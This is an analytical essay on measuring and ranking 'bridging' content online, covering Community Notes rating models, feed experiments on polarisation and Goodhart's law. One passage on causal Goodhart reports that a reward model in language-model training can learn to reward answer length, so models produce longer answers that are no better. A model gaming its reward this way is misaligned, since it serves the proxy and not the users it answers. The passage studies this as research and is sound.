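A note can also stay hidden because too few people rated it. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran the algorithm on simulated raters whose disagreements all lay on one line, as the model assumes. When every rater rated every note, the algorithm failed to publish 1.3% of the helpful notes. With ratings as sparse as on X, it failed to publish more than 40% in every condition they tried. So the missing axis can't be the only reason good notes stay hidden.

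Notes in small language communities are especially likely to lack ratings. Suppose X publishes 5% of notes with few ratings and 20% of notes with many, whatever their language. If half of all notes have few ratings, the overall publication rate is 12.5%. A language in which 80% of notes have few ratings has a rate of only 8%, although the rule treats its notes like any others. To separate the effect of rating counts from any other differences between languages, Andreou and Sirivianos recalculated each language's rate as if its notes had the same distribution of rating counts as notes worldwide.

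| Language | Notes | Median ratings per note | Published | Published, adjusted for ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,334,630 | 37 | 10.85% | 10.85% |
| Japanese | 180,687 | 43 | 14.70% | 13.45% |
| Arabic | 12,652 | 18 | 12.24% | 18.41% |
| Hindi | 2,540 | 31 | 8.39% | 9.29% |
| Greek | 1,921 | 19 | 7.76% | 11.68% |
| Korean | 916 | 15 | 14.19% | 22.83% |

The Greek shortfall disappears after the adjustment, so it seems to come from a lack of ratings. Hindi stays below the global rate, and the study can't show whether this is due to the topics of the notes, the mix of raters or something else. Korean has the fewest notes in the table but an above-average rate even before the adjustment, so languages with few notes don't all have low rates.

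The adjusted figures are less certain than they look. Publishing a note lets more people see and rate it, so adjusting for rating counts may also remove some of the rule's own effect. Greek notes with fewer than 100 ratings do slightly worse than similar notes elsewhere, and those with more do better, so the overall figure hides two opposite differences. Andreou and Sirivianos identified languages by script and accent marks, a rough method that counts most Spanish notes as Portuguese.

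Still, the figures suggest that X should recruit more raters in these languages before it changes the rule for them. Getting more information out of each rating might also help. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) give more weight to raters whose judgements are more consistent with the estimated quality of notes, once the model accounts for viewpoint. Their model matched the accuracy of the existing model with 26% to 40% fewer ratings. They tested it on heavily rated notes from the months before the 2024 American election, so the gain may not carry over to Greek.

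### The case for one axis

Goyal and colleagues give two serious reasons for keeping a single axis. First, a typical rater scores fewer than 1% of all notes, so any extra factor has to be estimated from very little data and may capture noise, which would also make the quality estimates less reliable. Second, one dimension accounts for more than 83% of the variation in roll-call votes in the US Congress. The second reason is weaker because parties press legislators to vote together. Andreou and Sirivianos cite Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks (2014), who showed that strong party polarisation can make votes fit a single dimension even if legislators differ on several underlying issues.

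X gives a similar reason for using only one dimension. According to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), X wanted to avoid overfitting while the set of contributors was small, and it expects to add dimensions as the number grows. That reason is weaker now that there are over a million raters, and the test on hidden ratings directly supports a second dimension.

It doesn't support using many more axes. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* used 200 dimensions for a different purpose, measuring how similar raters are, and its model matched the observed ratings very closely, scoring 0.962 out of 1. But with 200 factors for each of 406,181 raters and 372,980 notes, the model has about 156 million adjustable numbers to fit 34.6 million ratings. A model that flexible can match observed ratings closely whether or not its 200 dimensions correspond to real divides, so the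 close match doesn't show how many axes a designer should use.

One axis also makes the publication rule easier to explain, since a note needs support from both sides of a line, and easier to satisfy. If raters are spread evenly between the two sides, five raters chosen at random include someone from each side 94% of the time. Two axes divide raters into four corners, and if raters are spread evenly among them, five raters cover all four only 23% of the time. A rule that required support from every corner would need many more ratings, which would probably be hardest to get in languages with few raters.

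### What no small map can represent

Adding axes until the predictions stop improving doesn't guarantee that the map represents everyone's preferences. Suppose three residents rank three uses for an empty plot of land.

| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Library | Playground | Car park |
| Ben | Playground | Car park | Library |
| Cem | Car park | Library | Playground |

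The residents and the proposals can be placed on a flat map, but not on a line, so that everyone prefers whichever proposal is nearer. On a line, the point halfway between any two proposals would separate the residents who prefer one from those who prefer the other. But each resident disagrees with the other two about one pair. Ben alone prefers the playground to the library, Cem alone prefers the car park to the playground, and Ana alone prefers the library to the car park. One of the three has to be between the other two, and no single point can separate that person from both neighbours. The Community Notes equation with one axis fails for a similar reason, since the difference between two notes' predicted ratings can change sign only once along the line.

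Thorburn, Polukarov and Ventre (2022), in *Error in the Euclidean Preference Model*, set out the general theorem, which Anna Bogomolnaia and Jean-François Laslier proved in 2007. If a map has fewer dimensions than both the number of people minus one and the number of options minus one, there are some sets of rankings it cannot represent. For 1,000 people and 50 proposals, a map needs at least 49 dimensions to represent every possible set.

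Thorburn and colleagues then found that if rankings are completely random and the map has few dimensions, almost no set of rankings fits it. In some cases, the closest ranking the map can represent disagrees with a new random ranking on at least 7% of pairs of options, on average.

People's actual preferences are far from random. Someone's view on immigration is a good predictor of their view on climate policy, which is why a single axis predicts ratings as well as it does. For this reason, and because Community Notes uses ratings instead of rankings, the 7% is not an estimate of its error. But the theorem does mean that a designer who uses a small map should expect it to leave out some preferences, and has to find out whether the omissions affect the goal.

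### An audit for other measures

The same approach works for any measure built on a model of who disagrees with whom. Polis serves as the example here.

1. List the divides that the goal concerns and those that the model can represent. Include divides that involve people who seldom vote, because refitting the model can't reveal a disagreement that never reached the data. On Community Notes, the most active 10% of raters supply 61.5% of the ratings.
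2. Save a copy of the data, rebuild the measure, and check that the copy reproduces the original's decisions before changing anything. An early one-axis version by Andreou and Sirivianos separated the notes X had published from those it had rejected almost perfectly, with a score of 0.993 out of 1.
3. Hide some of the votes, add one axis at a time, and compare the predictions with the hidden votes. In a consultation with 3,000 votes, 2% is only 60, so it is better to hide a tenth and repeat the test with many random splits. Run it on shuffled votes as well.
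4. Learn people's positions from some topics and predict their votes on others. If the new axis doesn't help there, it may reflect only the subject matter.
5. Find statements that look alike on the old axes, differ on the new one and have similar numbers of votes. Compare their scores, then recalculate the scores with the new axis and the existing rule. If the scores hardly change, adding the axis won't be enough, and any remedy has to include the rule.
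6. Compare languages, regions and other groups, both before and after adjusting for how many votes their statements received.
7. Ask the people affected whether the statements that lose out deserve a better score, given the goal as stated in words. If they do, change the rule or the model and repeat the audit.

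## Testing a measure against changes in attitudes

An audit can reveal preferences that a measure leaves out, but it can't show whether people who see high-scoring items come to understand or trust their opponents. To find that out, researchers have to measure attitudes too, and that measure may also be flawed.

Experiments on bridging often report the gap on a feeling thermometer between people's warmth towards their own party and their warmth towards the other. Suppose a green voter gives greens 90 degrees and blues 20, a gap of 70. If a scandal lowers her rating of greens to 70 and her rating of blues stays at 20, the gap shrinks to 50. A researcher who looked only at the gap would report a large fall in affective polarisation, although the voter likes blues no better. The gap can also hide an improvement. If her ratings rose from 90 and 20 to 100 and 30, she would feel ten degrees warmer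 towards blues, but the gap would still be 70. Researchers can avoid both mistakes by publishing the two ratings separately.

### Reliability and validity

A measure is reliable if it gives similar values in similar conditions. To check a thermometer question, researchers can ask the same people twice, two weeks apart, when nothing relevant has happened in between. The closer the correlation between the two sets of answers is to 1, the more reliable the question.

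Low reliability makes real effects hard to detect. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, people's thermometer gaps had a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of about 35 degrees. With that spread, an experiment might compare the change in the gap among 1,000 people with a new feed and 1,000 with the old one. If people's first and second answers had a correlation of 0.8, the estimated effect would have a standard error (how much it would typically vary if the experiment were repeated) of about 1.0 degree. A two-degree effect would be about twice the standard error, roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the correlation were only 0.5, the standard error would be about 1.6 degrees, and the researchers would probably miss the same effect.

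A measure is valid if it tracks what it claims to measure, and a reliable measure may not be valid. The thermometer could consistently record how much greens like blues without recording whether they trust them. A green may like blues and still expect a blue official to break a promise. Greens may also like blues while holding false beliefs about them.

Researchers can check whether a measure is valid in several ways. People who rate the other party more warmly should also be more comfortable with friends from that party, because both answers should reflect the same attitude. Ratings should also predict behaviour, such as whether someone joins a committee with opponents. And they shouldn't change with something irrelevant, such as the time of day. Stray and colleagues think affective polarisation weakens support for democratic norms and can lead to violence, but they acknowledge that other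 scholars find little evidence for this.

The formula that ranks a feed has to be tested separately from the survey that measures attitudes. A designer has to show that ranking by the score changes attitudes, and that the survey questions capture the attitudes in the goal. Without both, the designer can't link the score to bridging.

### What a randomised test needs

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before the feeds change, so a later difference in attitudes probably comes from the feeds. But researchers who measure many attitudes can still find effects that aren't there. If a feed changes nothing and they test ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. They can reduce this risk by preregistering the study, which means publishing which outcomes they will test and how they will analyze them before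 they see the results.

Researchers should also report how uncertain their estimates are. A 95% confidence interval is calculated so that, if the experiment were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. If the interval includes zero, the feed may have had no effect, but the experiment hasn't shown that, because the interval may also include useful effects.

Many researchers have checked only that a new ranking changed what people saw. *Consensus or conflict*, a review of research on recommender systems and polarisation, concludes that studies of redesigned systems mostly show changes in what the systems recommend, not corresponding reductions in polarisation.

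### Exposure to opposing content

One easy way to score a feed is by the share of its posts that come from the other party. Chris Bail and colleagues tested the idea behind this measure in *Exposure to Opposing Views on Social Media Can Increase Political Polarization* (2018). They offered a randomly chosen group of American Twitter users money to follow an automated account for a month. The account shared messages from politicians, commentators and organisations on the other side. Republicans who followed the liberal account became substantially more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative account became slightly more liberal, but this change was not statistically significant.

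By that measure, those feeds had improved. But Bail and colleagues asked about opinions on policy, and bridging doesn't require opponents to agree. Their experiment is strong evidence against the idea that more exposure brings opinions together, but less direct evidence about trust.

Other experiments found little or no detectable change in polarisation. Stray and colleagues describe one by Levy (2021), in which people subscribed to news outlets with views opposed to their own. Their polarisation fell by 0.03 standard deviations, or just under one degree on the thermometer. Researchers working with Meta during the 2020 American election reduced how much Facebook users saw from like-minded sources and found no detectable effect on polarisation.

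More exposure to opposing posts therefore seems to help in some circumstances and harm in others, so the share of such posts is a poor measure of bridging by itself. It gives an insult and a thoughtful argument the same weight. Piccardi and colleagues suggest that this is why such experiments have had mixed results, and that researchers should look at what the posts express.

### When warmth and violence part company

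In the Strengthening Democracy Challenge, researchers tested 25 short interventions, chosen from 252 proposals by academics, practitioners and activists, on 32,059 American partisans. The interventions listed in Voelkel's (2024) summary for Science include a meditation on befriending opponents, a joint trivia quiz and a chatbot that corrected misperceptions about policy. None of the 25 was a feed. The researchers measured partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and support for partisan violence.

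Of the 25 interventions, 23 significantly reduced animosity, which expert forecasters had not expected. The most effective introduced people to likeable people with different political beliefs or emphasised an identity that both parties share. But the interventions that most reduced support for undemocratic practices were different ones, such as correcting false beliefs about what opponents think or warning that democracy could collapse.

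One intervention lowered partisan animosity but raised support for partisan violence. A team that had measured only animosity would have counted it as a success. With 25 interventions and three outcomes there are 75 results, so a single reversal might be due to chance. Still, different interventions worked best for different outcomes, which is a good reason not to treat warmth as a stand-in for other parts of a healthy relationship between opponents.

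Animosity fell easily in the Challenge, but the effects of a brief intervention may be short-lived. Stray and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood (2025), which found that attempts to reduce polarisation shifted the thermometer by 5.4 degrees on average. Most of these attempts were one-off, whereas a feed can influence people every day. The meta-analysis also raised serious doubts about how long the effects last and whether anyone could deliver such interventions to large populations.

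### A week with more or less hostility on X

Piccardi and colleagues tested such a daily influence on X, using the classifier that flags posts expressing at least four of eight anti-democratic or hostile attitudes. Their study appeared in Science in 2025, but the figures below come from their 2024 preprint. In July and August 2024, during the American presidential campaign, they recruited Democrats and Republicans whose feeds were at least 5% political. About a tenth of the posts these people saw were flagged.

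The researchers ran two experiments in parallel, each with its own control group. In both, participants used their normal feeds for three days. For the next seven days, a browser extension altered the feeds of the treated groups. In one experiment it moved flagged posts far down the feed, and in the other it added more of them. Altogether, 1,256 people completed the study. The table compares each treated group with its control group and gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

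| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to flagged posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked within the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger, asked within the feed | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |
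| Sadness, asked within the feed | −3.68 (−6.42 to −0.94) | +4.38 (1.00 to 7.76) |

All the scales run from 0 to 100. The most convincing result is that opposite changes to the feed had opposite effects. The outcome also avoids the thermometer's main flaw. Participants rated only the other party, so cooler feelings towards their own can't explain the result. About 74% of participants noticed no effect of the extension, so few are likely to have adjusted their answers to please the researchers. The effects didn't differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

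The effects on warmth are small and imprecise. After the experiment, the true benefit of removing hostile posts could have been anywhere from almost nothing to four degrees. The effects on emotions did not appear in the final survey. The researchers sent that survey the day after the treatment ended, so the study can't show how long the added warmth lasted. Science Media Centre Spain published a comment that lists the study's narrow setting as a limitation, since it covered one platform for a short time in a polarised election period.

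The results also don't show how much each hostile post matters. The extension pushed down an average of 85.4 flagged posts per user per day in one experiment and added only 10.9 in the other, yet the changes in warmth were about the same size. The added posts may have had more effect per post because they all matched the participant's politics, or because they came from other people's feeds. Since the classifier flagged every post above a cut-off, the experiments didn't test whether a post with seven hostile attitudes does more harm than one with four.

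In an analysis they had not planned beforehand, Piccardi and colleagues found that three of the eight attitudes were associated with colder feelings: partisan animosity, opposition to bipartisan cooperation and biased evaluation of politicised facts. A designer could use this result to choose which attitudes to test next, but it's too weak a basis for reweighting the score.

### Five rankers over six months

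The Prosocial Ranking Challenge included rankers that promote constructive content, one of which also demotes hostile content. Stray and colleagues ran it on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. A browser extension changed the feeds of five groups of 1,300 to 1,450 people each, while a control group of 2,729 people kept the platforms' own ranking.

- Uprank Bridging sorted posts and comments by the average of six of Jigsaw's bridging scores.
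- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic also subtracted scores for hostile qualities.
- Diverse Approval replaced political posts with others that a language model expected both parties to value.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of posts, mainly with posts that contradicted political stereotypes, such as a well-known liberal expressing doubts about immigration.
- Add News inserted posts from 95 news outlets with high reliability ratings, up to 15% of what a user saw in a day.

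Stray and colleagues preregistered ten primary outcomes and planned in advance to combine all five rankers for the main analysis. Their polarisation index averages two differences between the parties, one in how people feel towards each party and one in how comfortable they are with friends from it. The table gives effects in standard deviations of the control group, with those significant at the 5% level in bold.

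| Outcome | All five | Uprank Bridging | Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Diverse Approval | Challenging Stereotypes | Add News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affective polarisation | **−0.027** | −0.015 | **−0.042** | −0.011 | −0.020 | **−0.044** |
| Good experiences on the platforms | **−0.038** | −0.025 | −0.016 | −0.010 | **−0.064** | **−0.068** |
| Empathy with the other party | 0.012 | −0.004 | 0.032 | 0.058 | 0.027 | −0.049 |
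| Well-being | −0.003 | −0.006 | 0.003 | −0.013 | 0.013 | −0.016 |
| Support for partisan violence | 0.020 | −0.006 | 0.014 | 0.021 | 0.030 | 0.036 |
| Belief that the other party supports violence | 0.018 | 0.011 | −0.017 | −0.004 | 0.072 | 0.024 |
| Knowledge of the news | −0.024 | 0.041 | −0.028 | −0.019 | −0.019 | −0.089 |
| Trust in people generally | **0.062** | 0.025 | **0.097** | 0.078 | 0.041 | 0.068 |

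The row on experiences combines two of the primary outcomes, and trust was a secondary outcome. The other primary outcomes were time spent on the platforms and negative emotions. The team asked about emotions only in short surveys within the feed, and found no significant effect on any question in those surveys. Few people answered them, so the team could have missed effects of the size that Piccardi and colleagues found.

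All five rankers have a negative estimate for polarisation, and the 95% interval for the combined effect is roughly −0.051 to −0.003. This effect is very small. If the index followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the treated groups would be less polarised than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 50.8% of the time, compared with 50% if the rankers had no effect.

The thermometer gap fell by 1.5 degrees, but the 95% interval runs from about −3.0 to +0.1, so the change in the gap alone isn't significant by the usual standard. Stray and colleagues also analysed the two sides of the index separately. Positive feeling towards the other party rose by 0.025 standard deviations and positive feeling towards people's own party fell by 0.028, but neither change was significant. If these estimates are right, about half of the reduction in polarisation came from people becoming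 cooler towards their own side. The voter whose gap shrank from 70 to 50 is an extreme case of this pattern.

Stray and colleagues point out that polarisation in the United States has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year, so a fall of 1.5 degrees would reverse two and a half years of that increase. The comparison is correct, but the average gap in the study was about 40 degrees, and a fall of 1.5 degrees leaves 96% of that gap.

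### The other outcomes

The increase in trust looks encouraging, especially under Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, though the survey question asked about people in general, not political opponents. The direction of its scale also leaves some doubt about whether trust increased. On that scale, 0 meant "Most people can be trusted" and 100 meant "You can't be too careful". Stray and colleagues describe the effect as a 1.7-point increase in trust but don't mention reversing the scale. If they didn't reverse it, a positive effect would mean that people became more distrustful.

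Nothing in the table shows that people understood their opponents better. The estimates for empathy are positive for some rankers and negative for others, and none is significant. Challenging Stereotypes was meant to correct exaggerated ideas about opponents, yet its users were slightly more likely to believe that the other party supports violence, though this could easily be chance. Add News didn't improve knowledge of the news. Among participants who neither identified with nor leaned towards the Democrats, the five rankers together reduced this knowledge by 0.147 standard deviations. That reduction is statistically significant, but it is one of many subgroup comparisons and needs confirmation.

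Support for partisan violence didn't change significantly either. The interval for the five rankers together runs from about −0.015 to 0.055, so the experiment can't rule out an increase as large as the fall in polarisation. Given the reversal in the Strengthening Democracy Challenge, any larger trial should check for such an increase.

People reported worse experiences on the platforms. The questions covered meaningful connections, learning something useful, being affected negatively and seeing content that was bad for the world. The decline came mainly from Challenging Stereotypes and Add News, which added posts from accounts people hadn't chosen to follow. This decline is also the result least likely to be a false positive. Under a strict correction for multiple tests, which divides the significance threshold by the number of outcomes in the table (eight), the combined effect on experiences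 would still be significant, but the effects on polarisation and trust would not.

Time spent on the platforms varied more between rankers. The table shows the change in minutes per day, again with results significant at the 5% level in bold.

| Ranker | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.30 | 0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.37** | **0.48** | **−0.22** |
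| Diverse Approval | 0.06 | **−0.51** | 0.01 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | **−0.46** | **0.36** | −0.14 |
| Add News | **−0.38** | 0.19 | −0.04 |

People in the study averaged about three minutes a day on X on their computers, including those who never used it, so half a minute is about a sixth of the total. Diverse Approval reduced time on X, while the estimated effects of the other four rankers were positive. Diverse Approval also reduced the number of likes, shares and other actions across the three platforms, while Challenging Stereotypes increased it. A designer therefore can't assume that bridging always reduces engagement or that it never does.

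For all five rankers together, Stray and colleagues report −0.37 minutes on Facebook, +0.32 on X and −0.20 on Reddit. These figures are almost identical to those for the two Jigsaw rankers alone. A simple average of the five estimates for X would be only +0.13. The way the groups were combined could explain some of the difference, but a mistake in the table seems possible, so the results for the separate rankers are safer to rely on.

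### Whether the rankers can be told apart

Two of the five rankers, "Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic", have significant effects on polarisation. But the 95% intervals, calculated from the published standard errors, don't support the conclusion that these two work and the other three don't.

| Ranker | Effect on polarisation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Add News | −0.044 | −0.077 to −0.011 |
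| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 | −0.075 to −0.009 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.057 to 0.017 |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.052 to 0.022 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.046 to 0.024 |

The intervals overlap heavily. Even the largest difference, 0.033 between Add News and Diverse Approval, has an interval of roughly −0.072 to 0.006 after allowing for the control group they share. Stray and colleagues likewise note that the two Jigsaw rankers are not statistically distinguishable. This experiment doesn't establish that subtracting toxic content helped, though it may well have. A similar experiment would need about 5,000 people for each ranker to detect a true difference of 0.03 between two rankers four times out of five.

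The rankers were also tested under different conditions. The two Jigsaw rankers started on 6 September. The other three started on X and Reddit a month later and on Facebook on 21 October, only eight days before the pre-election survey opened. The Jigsaw rankers also reordered comments, whereas the others changed only posts. The team adjusted Diverse Approval several times while it was running, for example by widening the political range of the news sources and later removing local politics.

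The result for Diverse Approval is therefore hard to interpret. It provides no evidence that the measure reduces polarisation, but its interval includes effects as large as those of the two best rankers. The version tested also relied on a language model's predictions about two average partisans. A version based on actual votes by people who usually disagree, as in Polis or Community Notes, might perform better or worse.

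Several other features of the study limit how far its results apply. Recruits had to do at least 30% of their social media use on a computer, and 62% were Democrats or leaned that way. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for a week and 3,739 answered the final survey in January. Treated and untreated people dropped out at similar rates, so dropout probably didn't create the effects. When Stray and colleagues excluded everyone who had used X in the two weeks before treatment, the effect on polarisation shrank to −0.015 and was no longer significant. This may mean that most of the benefit comes from changing X, or only that the smaller sample was too noisy.

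Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopts such a ranking for everyone, because the extension couldn't alter feeds on phones and because users would then share less divisive content with one another. They also hope that people would write more constructive posts, though people might game the score instead.

### Choosing a different outcome

Researchers who measure only affective polarisation can miss a feed's other political effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased their engagement and made their political opinions more conservative. According to Stray and colleagues, affective polarisation did not change.

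William Brady and colleagues studied how accurately people perceive social norms, meaning what others in their community typically do or approve of. This outcome is closer to the "accurate beliefs" part of the bridging goal. If a few very hostile accounts dominate a feed, its readers may conclude that most people are hostile. The experiment ran on Bluesky for the eight weeks around the 2024 election (Northwestern University, 2026). Bluesky lets outsiders supply their own feeds, so the researchers could build and control all the algorithms they compared.

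Researchers randomly assigned 2,000 Republicans and Democrats to an engagement-based feed, a reverse-chronological feed or a feed they called "diversified extremity". According to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling*, the diversified extremity feed shows less of the accounts that engagement-based ranking usually amplifies too much. It aims to be more representative of the conversation on the platform, without judging the content of posts or trying to balance political views.

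*Detox for Social Media*, from Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research, reports that the engagement-based feed made people worse at perceiving social norms. Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement-based feed also increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. People with the diversified feed saw less contentious content and still enjoyed the platform, but so did people with the chronological feed. The experiment is therefore better evidence against engagement-based ranking than for the formula behind the diversified feed.

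A laboratory study suggests something similar. In the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, Jason Burton describes an experiment in which changing how an algorithm selected content affected how accurate and how polarised people's beliefs were. The effect on accuracy matters because beliefs could also become less polarised if everyone moved towards the same mistake.

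### Which measures have causal support

The strongest evidence supports text scores that identify hostile content, when a feed uses them to rank that content lower. Piccardi and colleagues found that this raised warmth towards the other party by about two degrees after a week, and that adding hostile content lowered it. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reports a reduction in polarisation over a longer period and on more platforms, which is consistent with their result. Its ranker also promoted constructive posts, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of demoting hostile ones.

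The evidence for promoting constructive language alone is weaker. The estimated effect of Uprank Bridging is in the right direction, but the true effect could easily be zero. The same is largely true of diverse approval, despite its popularity. Add News has better results than either, but its rule selects reliable news outlets and doesn't measure agreement or understanding across a divide, so its results show that a feed can reduce polarisation without a bridging score. The share of opposing content has the least support of these measures, since results from field experiments differ even on the direction of its effect.

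This support covers only part of the goal. The experiments show small changes in how warmly people feel towards opponents, and in one case part of the change was a cooling towards their own side. On Bluesky, the choice of feed affected how accurately people perceived social norms, which is related to understanding opponents but not the same. The increase in trust needs confirmation because of the doubt about the scale. None of these field experiments tested whether people became more willing to work with opponents on a shared task, or to state an unpopular view in front of them and stay in the conversation. Researchers could observe both in an online consultation, for example by randomly assigning participants to different rankings of the same statements and then inviting them to draft a proposal with someone from the other side.

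## What happens when the measure becomes the target

A score can do well in an experiment and still fail once a platform ranks everything by it. Suppose a forum receives 1,000 posts. For 980 of them, the bridging score equals the post's benefit (how much it helps people understand their opponents), and both are spread evenly from 0 to 0.9. The other 20 are platitudes that have no benefit but score 0.95, so a ranking by score puts them first. Yet the overall correlation between score and benefit is 0.87, which looks like strong support for the score.

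The average benefit of a post is 0.44. If the forum shows only the top 500 posts by score, the average rises to 0.65, and with the top 100 it reaches 0.69. With the top 20, it drops to zero because all 20 posts are platitudes. Selecting posts by score therefore helps the forum, unless it shows too few of them.

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote about monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) attributes the better-known wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

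### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarise them.

Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary error. A score is partly benefit and partly luck, so the posts with the highest scores tend to be lucky ones. Suppose benefit and error both follow bell curves, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. On average, a post that scores 2.5 points above the mean then has a benefit only 2 points above the mean. *Embedded Agency* treats this as the easiest problem to overcome, because a designer who knows the typical size of the errors can discount the scores. Polis does something similar when it smooths the agreement rates of comments with few votes.

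In extremal Goodhart, the relationship between proxy and goal changes at extreme values of the proxy. Approval of 70% on both sides may well indicate a good compromise, but a statement with 97% approval on both sides may be a platitude such as "Puppies are nice". Designers have trouble foreseeing this because ordinary data contain few extreme cases.

Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from the training of language models. Informative answers tend to be long, so a model that scores answers may learn to reward length, and selecting by its scores then produces longer answers that are no better. Similarly, people who understand each other often write "I see your point". If a platform promoted posts with that phrase, people would probably use it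 more without understanding anyone better.

Adversarial Goodhart is deliberate manipulation. A group that wants a false correction published might coordinate its ratings so that the correction seems to have support from both sides.

Collecting more votes reduces the effect of chance on a score, so it helps with the regressional problem. It does little to fix the other three, because the platitudes in the forum would get the same high score from a million voters as from a thousand.

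### The parts a measure leaves out

A measure without any error can also do harm if it covers only part of the goal. Suppose a town has 12 units of effort to divide between understanding, trust and room for disagreement, and the value of the result is

value = √understanding + √trust + √room for disagreement.

Because of the square roots, each extra unit of effort put into one part adds less than the one before. The organisers start with an even split, but they measure only understanding, so they keep moving effort towards it.

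| Understanding | Trust | Room for disagreement | Measured part | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 2.45 | 5.91 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 3.16 | 5.16 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.46 | 3.46 |

The measured part improves at every step while the total falls. The damage is easy to miss at first, because moving the first two units raises the measured part by 22% and lowers the total by only about 1%. Moving the last two lowers the total by a third.

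Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result of this kind. They imagine a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine that optimises a measure of only some of them. Their main assumptions are these:

- The person values more of every attribute, and the measure rises with each attribute it includes.
- Every increase in an attribute uses up some of a limited budget.
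- Large gains in one attribute can't make up indefinitely for losses in others. This holds, for example, if each attribute brings diminishing returns and extra units never become almost free.
- The machine continues until it has pushed the measure as high as it can go.
- At least one attribute outside the measure can fall far enough.

Under these assumptions, total value eventually drops below any level one cares to name, whichever attributes the measure includes.

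The last assumption matters a lot. In the town, trust can't fall below zero, so the total never falls below 3.46. If the organisers had started with 1 unit on each part and 9 unspent, the total would have begun at 3, and optimising understanding alone would have raised it slightly. But in reality, trust can turn into hatred, which is worse than no trust, so it may be more realistic to let trust fall below zero.

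The budget assumption is more open to dispute. A feed has a limited number of places, but one post can increase both understanding and trust. While such posts are plentiful, a feed that optimises understanding will probably increase trust as well. The two goals conflict only when the best measured result requires posts that damage trust or displace posts that build it. Platforms also rarely optimise anything completely. The theorem is a good reason to watch what a measure omits, but designers can't use it to predict how soon the harm will begin.

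Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the problem with an imaginary feed whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. If the feed optimises only two of these, whichever two they are, total value rises for a while, levels off and then falls below where it started.

They also examine two remedies. The first is to let the machine optimise the measure only in ways that leave everything else unchanged. This works in theory, but someone first has to know what "everything else" includes. The second is to keep changing the measure so that it always covers whatever people would currently gain most from increasing. Suppose the town starts with 1 unit of understanding, 4 of trust and 7 of room for disagreement, for a total of 5.65. Understanding is the right target at first, and moving 3 units to it from room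 for disagreement raises the total to 6. The organisers then have to stop or choose a new target. The proof requires that the machine wastes no resources and doesn't change the world faster than people can react.

### When optimisation helps

Optimising a proxy does not always end badly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study a measure *M* that equals the goal *G* plus an error *ξ*, and ask what happens to the goal as one selects an ever smaller share of items with the highest *M*. The answer depends mainly on how often very large errors occur. They are extremely rare if errors follow a bell curve, but common enough to fill the top of the list if errors follow a power law, in which their frequency declines much more slowly with their size.

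| Distribution of the goal | Distribution of the errors | Effect of stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Bell curve | The goal keeps improving |
| Even, between 0 and 1 | Exponential (fairly rare large errors) | The goal improves, then levels off |
| Even, between 0 and 1 | Power law | The goal improves, then falls back to the level of a random choice |
| Power law | Power law with smaller extremes | The measure becomes an excellent guide |

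These results assume that the errors are unrelated to the goal. In the third case, strict selection loses the benefit of moderate selection but does no worse than picking at random.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also estimate how selective one can safely be if large errors are common. With a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, one shouldn't select more narrowly than roughly the top half. With 0.99, the limit is about the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require 0.99995. A feed that shows 50 out of 5,000 candidate posts selects the top 1%, and bridging scores don't come close to that correlation. Even GPT-4's ratings of anti-democratic attitudes had a correlation of 0.75 with those of human coders. If the errors follow a bell curve, selection can be much stricter. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's approximation for that case, a measure with a correlation of 0.99 would remain informative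 down to about the top one in 50 billion.

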